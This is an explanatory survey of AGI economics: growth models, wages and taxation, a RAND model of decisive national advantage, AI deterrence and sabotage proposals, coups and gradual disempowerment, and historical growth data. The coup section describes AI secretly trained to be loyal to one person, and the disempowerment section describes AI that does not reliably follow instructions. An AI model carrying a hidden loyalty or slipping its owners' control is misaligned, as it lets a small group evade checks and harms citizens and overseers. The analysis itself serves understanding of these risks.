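*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last task to need humans will be checking AI's work, and that if this oversight remained essential, even at 1% of all work, it would be enough to prevent a singularity. Still, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.3, making the other 99% of work free would raise output about sevenfold, even if nobody moved into checking.

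Because of weak links, the dangers of AI may also arrive before most of its benefits. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI must take over the vast majority of weak links to produce large economic gains, while a criminal needs to break only one. AI that was superhuman only at software could be enough to hack the financial system.

### Epoch AI's model of the whole circuit

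*GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, models the feedback loop between investment and automation. In the model, investment buys chips and funds research that improves chips and software. Some of the computing power trains AI models, and larger training runs let AI do more kinds of tasks. The rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks. Their work raises output, and part of the extra output funds more chips and research.

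With GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, a common threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. World growth has recently averaged about 3%. GATE includes weak links, but its default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's value. Digital workers also multiply much faster than people.

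In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) tested whether other obstacles would slow growth in the model. They assumed that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three obstacles, growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as in the best years of East Asia's economic booms.

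However, the default simulation also has the economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The simulation implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. They suggest that investors may be spending too little, but admit they can't fully explain the gap. An error in the model seems more likely to explain most of the gap.

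*GATE* may be wrong to assume that any task becomes automatable with enough computing power and research, and that AI without robots can replace every worker, including bricklayers and nurses. In the model, a single planner makes all the investment decisions for everyone's benefit, so there is no competition between AI companies and there are no wages, prices or interest rates to compare with real ones. The model may also underestimate the pace of change, because it has no progress in technologies other than AI and can't produce a software intelligence explosion without extreme growth in the whole economy.

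### Robots that build robots

Without robots, AI would eventually run short of useful work. 80,000 Hours imagines a world in which everyone has a hundred PhDs checking every small decision. Another chip would then earn less than it cost, so the reinvestment loop would stop.

Robots could do the hands-on work as well, including building chip factories, power plants and more robots. Twice as many robots with twice as many factories can make about twice as much, so each round of investment can fund another that is just as productive. 80,000 Hours cites work by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 raise growth to 30% a year in a standard economic model. It also estimates that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could instead make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots.

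*The industrial explosion* describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the factories can build copies of themselves about once a year. In the third, very small machines assemble products almost atom by atom. This stage is the most speculative because it depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

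The one-year estimate can be checked against real supply chains. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder draws on the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Making steel, for example, takes ore, power, furnaces and the machine tools that make furnaces. He uses the tables to estimate how quickly all this equipment could produce a second set of itself if labour were free. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the same method and finds that physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now.

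Energy is the tightest limit on growth. Even with free energy, *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which cuts the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then be the main limits. Thermodynamics also sets a minimum on the energy needed to turn ore and air into useful materials. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder doesn't regard shortages of raw materials as a hard barrier, and he thinks output could still double about once a year under heavy regulation.

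These rates assume an economy that puts its output into more equipment instead of consumer goods. The first doubling would take longer, because machine tools and similar goods are a small part of what factories make today. Binder's method also assumes that robots have already replaced all human labour. The method gives good evidence that supply chains would allow growth far above 3% in that case, but it can't show whether or when robots will be able to do all the work.

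### When wages rise and when they collapse

In the example with desk work and hands-on work, wages double when desk work becomes free, if labour is the only cost. The economy produces twice as much, and all the income goes to people doing hands-on work. If robots later do that work for $2 an hour, few employers will pay a person much more than $2. Wages can therefore rise through most of the transition and collapse at the end.

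Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh analyse this pattern in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) as a race between automation and investment. Automation pushes workers into fewer tasks, where they compete with each other for jobs. Investment gives them more equipment, which makes them more productive. According to the summary in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, wages may rise, stagnate or collapse, depending on the scenario.

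Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines gradually learn to do more complex ones. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of tasks people can do, wages collapse once machines reach that limit. Wages may fall earlier if automation moves faster than investment, because too many displaced workers then compete for the remaining jobs. A shortage of a fixed resource, such as land, would make the fall worse. Automating research could instead raise wages along with other incomes.

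*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar turning point. While AI can do only some essential tasks, workers move to the remaining ones, where they are scarce and well paid. Once AI can do every task, the human share of income falls towards zero.

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) divides work into "bottleneck" work, which growth depends on, and "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. In its model, AI takes over all the bottleneck work as computing power grows, but people may keep some of the supplementary work. Workers' wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same job, so someone whose work takes a lot of computing power to reproduce would still be well paid. But labour's share of income approaches zero, because the rest of the economy keeps growing with the supply of computing power.

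Jones and Tonetti find the opposite if some essential tasks always need people. Automated tasks become so cheap that almost all spending goes on human work, and the labour share rises towards 100%. In an intermediate case, where the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, the labour share settles at around 63%. Their examples of lasting human work include running a kindergarten classroom and playing professional sports. A kindergarten may be a bottleneck if parents can't work without one, but growth seems unlikely to depend on professional sports.

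A lower labour share doesn't always mean lower wages. If the share halves from 60% to 30% while output triples, total wages rise by half. Workers are worse off if the share falls quickly and growth comes slowly.

### Spending, saving and the tax base

A common objection to predictions of explosive growth is that mass unemployment would leave too few customers. Workers spend most of what they earn, so a fall in wages reduces sales and gives companies less reason to expand. 80,000 Hours replies that wages would first boom in jobs AI can't yet do. It adds that more than half of Americans have a net worth above $100,000 and would quickly become multimillionaires. It also points out that governments already tax about a quarter of GDP and redistribute most of it.

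The argument about wealth is the weakest of these. Nearly half of Americans have less than $100,000, and someone with that much would need a twentyfold gain to reach $2 million. Many people's savings are in houses, whose prices may not rise in line with AI profits. Spending on chips, power plants and robots could replace some of the lost consumer demand, but only while investors expect someone to buy what the new equipment makes.

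Saving creates a reinforcing loop. Suppose workers save 5% of their income and owners of capital save 40%. If the labour share falls from 60% to 40%, total saving rises from 19% to 26% of national income. More money is then available to invest in AI, which may take over more work and lower the labour share further. The growth models above mostly leave this loop out. Jones and Tonetti fix investment at 20% of GDP, and GATE's planner acts for one average household that both works and owns the capital.

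The effect on taxes depends heavily on growth. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%.

| Labour share | Tax revenue as a share of GDP | Growth in GDP needed to keep revenue level |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | none |
| 40% | 21% | 14% |
| 10% | 16.5% | 45% |

An economy growing by 20% a year makes up for even the largest loss in the table in about two years. At 2% a year, this takes nineteen years, and the government also has to support people who have lost their jobs. Automation is therefore dangerous for public finances when it replaces workers without making the economy grow much faster. A government in that position might raise taxes on the remaining workers, which gives employers another reason to automate, or cut benefits, which reduces demand.

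Governments can also change what they tax. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, argues that taxes on consumption can replace taxes on wages when AI has replaced much human labour but people still consume most of what the economy makes. Owners of AI companies would then pay tax on the profits they spend but not on those they reinvest, so the reinvestment loop could continue. But owners who reinvest nearly everything would pay very little tax for years.

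In the later stage, AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources for themselves. Taxes on human consumption then cover a shrinking share of the economy, so Korinek and Lockwood consider taxing the AI systems directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing resource such as a forest, because taking more now leaves less to grow.

Suppose a stock of AI worth $1 trillion grows by 30% a year, and the government could tax away 10% of its value at the start of each year. If the government starts taxing immediately, the stock grows by 20% a year and is worth about $6 trillion after ten years. If it waits ten years, the stock is worth about $14 trillion, and the same tax rate raises more than twice as much a year from then on. But people who lose their jobs in the first year can't wait ten years for support. In Korinek and Lockwood's analysis, the best tax rate depends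 on how much people value income now over income later.

A tax on robots or computing power would weaken the reinvestment loop, which would slow growth but give people more time to adapt. Companies might respond by moving their data centres abroad. A government could instead own shares in AI companies through a public fund and receive part of the profits directly. Countries that import their AI have fewer options, since they could lose revenue from taxes on wages while most of the profits go to companies elsewhere.

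## Theory: how an early lead or cheap AI labour shifts power

A country that imports its AI may still catch up by copying the leader and investing at home, as lagging countries often did with earlier technologies. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) works out when a lead in AGI would fade this way and when it would keep growing.

### When a lead keeps growing

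Sytsma's model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how capable their AI is. The deployment gap is the difference in how much work their economies give to AI. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centres and power that AI runs on, and the capital gap covers other equipment, such as factories and machines.

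Each of these gaps widens the others. Better AI is worth using in more jobs, so a lead in technology becomes a lead in deployment. Wider use produces data and experience, which improve the technology. Better technology and wider use both raise income, which the leader can spend on hardware to use still more AI. Higher productivity also attracts investment in factories and machines, which raises income further.

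Meanwhile, each lead tends to fade as the follower copies and invests. In the simplest version of the model, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Once any initial head start is over, two equations then decide the outcome (the letters here are simpler than Sytsma's):

Yearly change in technology gap = p × deployment gap − f × technology gap

Yearly change in deployment gap = q × technology gap − g × deployment gap

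Here p is how strongly wider use improves the leader's technology, and q is how strongly better technology widens its use. The rates at which the two leads fade on their own are f and g. If both rates are positive, the leads fade when f × g is larger than p × q and grow when it is smaller.

Suppose the two leads are the same size and each would fade by 20% a year on its own. If p and q are both 0.1, the leads shrink by only about 10% a year. At 0.2 they stay the same, and at 0.3 they grow by about 10% a year. The model measures gaps in logarithms, so doubling a gap turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one.

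When p and q are 0.3, the follower is still copying the leader's technology, but the leader learns from using AI faster than the follower can copy. An intelligence explosion in the leading bloc would make f negative, so the technology gap would widen even if the feedback from deployment were weak. Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. It is sufficient only if the acceleration stays mostly in one bloc. If the follower soon automated its own research or stole the leader's models, both blocs could accelerate without the gap growing.

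A hardware shortage limits how much AI the leader can use, but it ends up holding back mainly the follower if the leader's extra income lets it buy chips faster than the follower can. Sytsma tests reinvestment rates from 0.3% of GDP a year (close to what the world spent on cloud infrastructure in 2025) to 10% (a wartime effort).

Nobody has measured most of these quantities for AGI, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from wide ranges.

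| Result after 20 years | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The gap tends to close | 21% |
| The gap tends to widen, but the leader is less than 100 times richer | 28% |
| The leader is at least 100 times richer | 51% |

To open a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the leader then spent 10% of its GDP on hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire GDP for ten years to match one year of that spending. In the middle row, the leader ended up only about 30% richer on average.

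Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Of the other 82, the main cause of the gap was reinvesting income in hardware in 80 runs and the loop between deployment and technology in two.

These counts depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't real-world odds. The technology gap's own yearly change could be anything from a 30% decline to 50% growth, all equally likely, so about 2,500 runs had an intelligence explosion built in. Nearly 80% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Lasting dominance is therefore possible in the model without an explosion, but it is rarely extreme. The 50% figure also rests on guesses, such as that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up stays out of the follower's reach.

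A longer head start made the gap larger but had little effect on whether it closed. When investment responded quickly, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46% to 62%, while the share of gaps that closed stayed near 20%. This follows almost directly from the equations, because the head start determines only the gap's initial size, and whether it then grows or shrinks depends on the strength of the feedback.

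### When the follower can still respond

Sytsma then tested policies that the follower adopts once the leader is five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have opened.

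| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helps most when there is an explosion. In that case, strong denial prevents about 25% of hundredfold gaps if it starts early, but half as many if it starts once the gap is fivefold. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force. Without an explosion, though, force matters a great deal, and strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points.

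The simulations leave out how a follower would carry out these policies. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income may be unable to cut off the leader's chip supply. Acting earlier would be easier, but the follower would then know less about whether the gap would widen.

The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, though its timing would probably change. The model further assumes that nobody loses control of AI, that no misuse or accidents disrupt the economy, and that the strength of each feedback stays constant. Sytsma notes that if followers copied faster as they fell further behind, the gap would become very large but eventually stop growing.

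Accidents could also change who comes out ahead. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares the competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. RAND suggests in its summary that a country that was not first to advanced AI could later pull ahead by managing these risks even modestly better.

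### What an economic lead can buy

A country a hundred times richer than its rival might still be unable to invade it if the rival has nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea. It has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, a country in its position would have needed a powerful ally.

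AGI could overcome this protection only by making possible either a first strike that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon considers both unlikely. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment, and could never test the whole plan in advance. If a country has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 13%.

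A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a rival could smuggle bombs into the country or send them by sea. Countries can also respond to each new threat, for example by using decoys or disconnecting their command systems from outside networks.

Fearon makes a strong case against the idea that the first country with AGI could conquer a nuclear-armed rival. His case is weaker for countries without nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AI could help an attacker seize less important territory even from a nuclear power. The leading country could also withhold chips or AI services from a poorer country without threatening to invade. Countermeasures take time, so a very sudden lead would be more dangerous than a gradual one.

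### How fear of a lead becomes dangerous

Leaders act on what they believe AI can do. If a government thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive lead, it may speed up its own programme, hide its progress or prepare to sabotage the rival's. The rival may see these moves as hostile and respond in kind, which confirms the first government's fears. This reinforcing loop can occur even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on leaders' expectations, and Brundage warns that a state might strike first if it believed a rival could soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

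Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states have to guess what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks that racing itself leads companies and states to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but competitors have strong reasons to hide their progress.

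In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no state would make such a bid, because every state would expect this response.

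Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the proposal assumes the first state with superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage even over nuclear-armed rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn these threats into workable deterrence.

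AI progress offers no trigger for a response as clear as a nuclear attack. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a company could add computing power and enlarge its training runs so gradually that a rival never found the moment to act. But he also notes that unclear limits can still deter, and that a small cyberattack could serve as a warning before more serious action.

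*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. Progress inside a data centre is harder to observe than a missile launch, and a sudden algorithmic advance might leave little time to respond.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missile strikes could stop them, and the threat of such strikes could lead to war. Deterrence by sabotage, known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, whereas nuclear deterrence works best when each side's weapons can survive an attack. Yet the owners of AI projects have good reason to protect them from thieves and spies. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might avoid the highest level of cybersecurity and build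 data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

Delaney gives rough odds for a case in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it. He puts the chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered at 70%. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. These figures imply a 42% chance of such a delay, made up of a 25% chance that the United States then backs down and a 17% chance that it keeps going. The second outcome is the path most likely to lead to a major war.

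Other proposals are meant to reduce the reward for attacking. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, because an attack that could do only limited damage would be less tempting. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurances between rivals. These proposals conflict with MAIM, because the more resilient an AI project is, the less its owner has to fear from sabotage.

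A treaty would be hard to verify because military and civilian AI look much alike. To check that a rival was complying, inspectors would need to see its military and commercial secrets. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by requiring different hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to large markets. But a state that expects AI to bring it decisive power might give up those benefits and cheat.

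### Why cheaper attack and defence need not cancel out

AI could shift the balance between attack and defence even if it makes both cheaper. Suppose a criminal could earn $10,000 by breaking into a clinic's computers. If the attack costs $50,000, it would lose money, so the clinic gets by with weak security. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of the attack and the cost of repairing the weakness from $50,000 to $500 each. The attack becomes profitable at once. The clinic can afford the repair, but it may need months to test and install it on equipment that patients depend on. Until then, the clinic is less safe than it was before the costs fell.

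Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could keep pace in mostly digital areas such as cybersecurity, because AI can speed up both. They see a bigger mismatch in biology. AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.

The risk of an attack also depends on how many people are able to carry one out. Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly virus if they could. If only 10,000 people have the skills, there is about a 0.1% chance that any of them would do it. If AI gave the skills to 100 million people, about ten would. Fearon thinks this spread of destructive power to individuals and small groups is a greater danger than AGI-aided conquest. States may hold back from biological attacks because they fear retaliation or infecting their own people, but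 these fears may not stop an individual.

In conventional war, Fearon expects AI to help the defender more, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons make them easier to hit. Generals might also be less willing to start a war if cyberattacks left them unsure whether their own systems would work. However, one side might be able to disable its rival's systems while protecting its own, which could give it a large advantage until the rival caught up.

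Governments may respond to these dangers by limiting access to the most capable models. This gives trusted defenders time to prepare, but it also concentrates power in the few organisations that have access.

### Seizing power with fewer people

A coup usually needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse an order or warn others. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need. According to Fearon's essay for Kreps and colleagues, the three worry that heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects could create an AI workforce loyal to one person. Such loyalty could be hard to detect, and the workforce might control armies of robots and drones.

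Suppose a plot needs 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is less than 1%. With 20 people, it is 82%. Automation is therefore part of a reinforcing loop, because each job that loyal AI takes over gives the leader more capacity to act and leaves fewer people who could resist the next replacement. Chan and colleagues add that people with privileged or secret access to leading AI could use it for targeted persuasion of key decision-makers.

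The hardest part for the plotters may be getting control of the AI. Engineers train it, other people test it, and armed forces take years to replace soldiers with machines. Someone could notice a hidden loyalty during that time. Copies of one model also tend to behave alike, so a million copies may all refuse illegal orders if the developers have successfully trained the model to refuse them, or all obey one person if someone has secretly trained it to.

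The best safeguard is probably to keep power divided. If courts, legislatures, rival companies and different parts of the armed forces all have AI of similar quality, a small group has much less of an advantage. Outside experts could inspect models for hidden loyalties, and military systems could require approval from several people. These checks have to be in place before armed forces depend on AI. Spreading models widely is a weaker safeguard than dividing control over weapons, because giving everyone a capable chatbot would do little against someone who already controlled the armed drones.

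### Governments that no longer need workers

Even an elected government might neglect its citizens if it stopped depending on their work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people because most state revenue comes from oil. If AI produced most of a country's income, its government could raise money without healthy, educated workers. It might then spend less on schools and hospitals. People would become less productive and have less bargaining power, which would give the government even less reason to invest in them.

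*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a similar scenario as a "tail risk", an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He thinks advanced AI and humanoid robots could end the mutual dependence between workers and the owners of capital. Elites would then have reasons to undo reforms such as public education, and little reason to support a universal basic income for people who lost their jobs.

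Carvalho describes two other loops that could make this worse. Governments competing with foreign rivals might exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies could then buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics, and use their new political power to keep the exemptions. People might also stop learning skills they expect AI to make worthless, so human productivity would fall and AI would overtake them sooner. In this scenario, AI may not cause a boom in growth, and GDP could even shrink. That would leave less to redistribute than most of the growth models in the previous section predict.

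A government that doesn't need its citizens' work can still serve them. Retired people do little paid work, but many democracies spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare, partly because retired people vote. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it saved much of the revenue in a public fund. Citizens could likewise use the political power they have now to secure a share in AI companies or a legal right to part of the companies' profits.

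But votes protect people only if the government keeps holding fair elections and accepting the results. A general strike can force a government to back down when the economy needs workers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI replaces both workers and soldiers, citizens may have no way to defend their votes or their shares. The intelligence curse is therefore much more dangerous if one group also controls the security forces.

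Cheap, openly available models would help people start businesses and would limit the power of a few AI companies. But even a free model needs chips to run on, and if most income goes to the owners of chips and robots, people who have only the model may earn very little. Carvalho thinks competition policy could be an important tool, though he notes that mutual dependence could break down even if no small group of companies dominates AI. Wider ownership of chips and robots would address the loss of income more directly.

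### Losing influence without a coup

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence without anyone trying to take it, as companies and governments come to need them less. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that people could give up control in small, voluntary steps.

Competition drives this loop. A company that waits for human approval is slower than one that lets AI decide, so it must hand over more decisions or lose business. Its staff then get less practice at judging those decisions, which makes the next handover easier to justify. Chan and colleagues describe the same danger in AI research, where people who no longer do the work may lose the expertise to notice what is going wrong. The volume of decisions can also outgrow human review. A government office with 100 people who can each review 50 decisions a day could check all of 5,000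 daily decisions, but only 0.1% if AI made five million.

The changes could also spread between institutions. An AI-run company with few employees might use its profits to lobby for weaker rules. Weaker rules would let other companies remove people from decisions, and those companies would then have their own reasons to lobby. No single change would look like a seizure of power, so there might be no obvious moment to resist.

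However, people can delegate tasks without giving up control. Millions of people own shares through pension funds and can benefit from the profits without managing the companies. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the owners could tell them to slow down or return some decisions to people. Governments could also require every company to keep a person in charge of certain decisions, so that no company lost business by doing so. Gradual disempowerment is most plausible if AI systems don't reliably follow instructions, or if their owners want to change course but can't agree to do it together.

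Rules like these are hardest to keep between rival states. A government that requires human approval for military decisions may fear losing to a faster opponent. Wider access to AI makes a coup harder because no group has a monopoly, but it could also add to this pressure by creating more competitors, each with a reason to hand decisions to AI before the others do.

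## The historical record of accelerating growth and slow adoption

For most of history, better technology allowed populations to grow, and larger populations produced more inventions. This is the oldest example of the kind of feedback loop that AI might create, and economists have used it to argue both for and against the view that economic growth will accelerate.

### Twelve thousand years of growth

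The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something and that anyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology then improves faster when there are more people. He also assumed that technology limits how many people the land can feed. Together, these assumptions imply that a world with twice as many people has twice the percentage growth rate. His figures fit this roughly:

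| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

If the model were exactly right, the last column would be constant. It varies about threefold, while population grows more than a thousandfold.

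Kremer's second test uses regions that rising seas cut off from each other at the end of the ice age. His model predicts that the largest regions, which started with the most people, would advance fastest. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The chance of the two orders matching at random is 1 in 24. But the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, so population may not be the reason.

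David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Roodman added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry over into later growth. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite, most likely around 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never does is 1 in 10^69.

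Roodman illustrates why growth accelerates with a simple economy that starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If all four inputs double, output quadruples, because twice as many workers and machines each produce twice as much. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next period each input triples and output rises ninefold, to 36 units.

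Roodman takes the result as a sign that growth is unstable and could spike or collapse, not as a forecast of infinite output. When he let the simulated economy use up natural resources, output exploded and then crashed. An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected, apparently as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

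*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, with jumps in the growth rate between them. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would double every 6.3 years once industry had fully taken over. If the next jump is as large as the earlier ones, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks.

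Hanson's model hasn't predicted growth well since. The same extrapolation method gave 1976 or 1996 as the date of the next jump. The model also puts the midpoint of the shift from farming to industry in 2020, which implies that world output should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years by then, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

### Weak data and a century of steady growth

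Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-off change explains this at least as well as a long acceleration does.

Kremer's main source for later centuries is a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021) argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that most of the atlas's country figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for AD 1 partly because it fitted the smooth, rising curve they expected. A curve fitted to these numbers therefore partly reflects McEvedy and Jones's assumptions.

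In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he argued that the better data since 1500 show growth speeding up over several centuries, a pattern that a model with a few sudden jumps fits badly. Roodman's model also fits this period poorly. When he fitted it only to earlier data, it underestimated output in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and it has overestimated growth since 1990.

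Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up (Tom Davidson, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, 2021). This is the bigger problem for anyone who expects growth to keep accelerating. Kremer argues that people had fewer children as they became richer, so higher output stopped producing more inventors. 80,000 Hours argues that AI and robots would restore the old feedback loop, because a richer economy could build more workers. This is a plausible explanation of the slowdown, but it assumes that AI can do what the missing inventors would have done, which population data can't show.

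### Ideas that take more research to find

More researchers don't always mean faster progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results in several industries and found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity, meaning the percentage improvement per researcher, fell by about 7% a year for chips and, according to the 2017 version of the paper, about 5% a year for crop yields. Across the whole US economy, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

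Productivity in drug research has partly recovered from a steep decline. Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020) quotes published figures showing that research effort rose ninefold, while productivity fell 11-fold by 2007 and then recovered to a fifth of its starting level by 2014. Scannell finds that the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending fell a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. The modest improvement since then came partly from drugs for rare diseases, which help fewer patients.

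The usual conclusion is that growth fades unless research effort keeps rising. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. But the chip figures also support a more optimistic reading. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so it is not surprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first.

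Between the early 1970s and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, so the returns to research effort (r) were about 5. Similar estimates are about 0.4 for the whole economy and about 0.2 for corn. Fully automated research would accelerate if r were above 1. Research productivity fell in all three cases, so we can't use the fall alone to predict whether automated research would speed up or fade. That depends on whether AI research is more like chip research or corn research, and direct estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1.

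### Forty years to electrify the factory

Even a very useful invention may do little for the economy until people reorganise their work around it. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had power stations a few years later. Yet in 1899, 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, as Paul David (1990) found in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Both figures took about two more decades to reach 50%. The large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s, when it grew faster than in the previous decade in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing.

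The delay had a lot to do with how factories were built. As History News Network explains, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine, with several floors of machines packed around it and drive belts all running at the same speed. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but changed little else.

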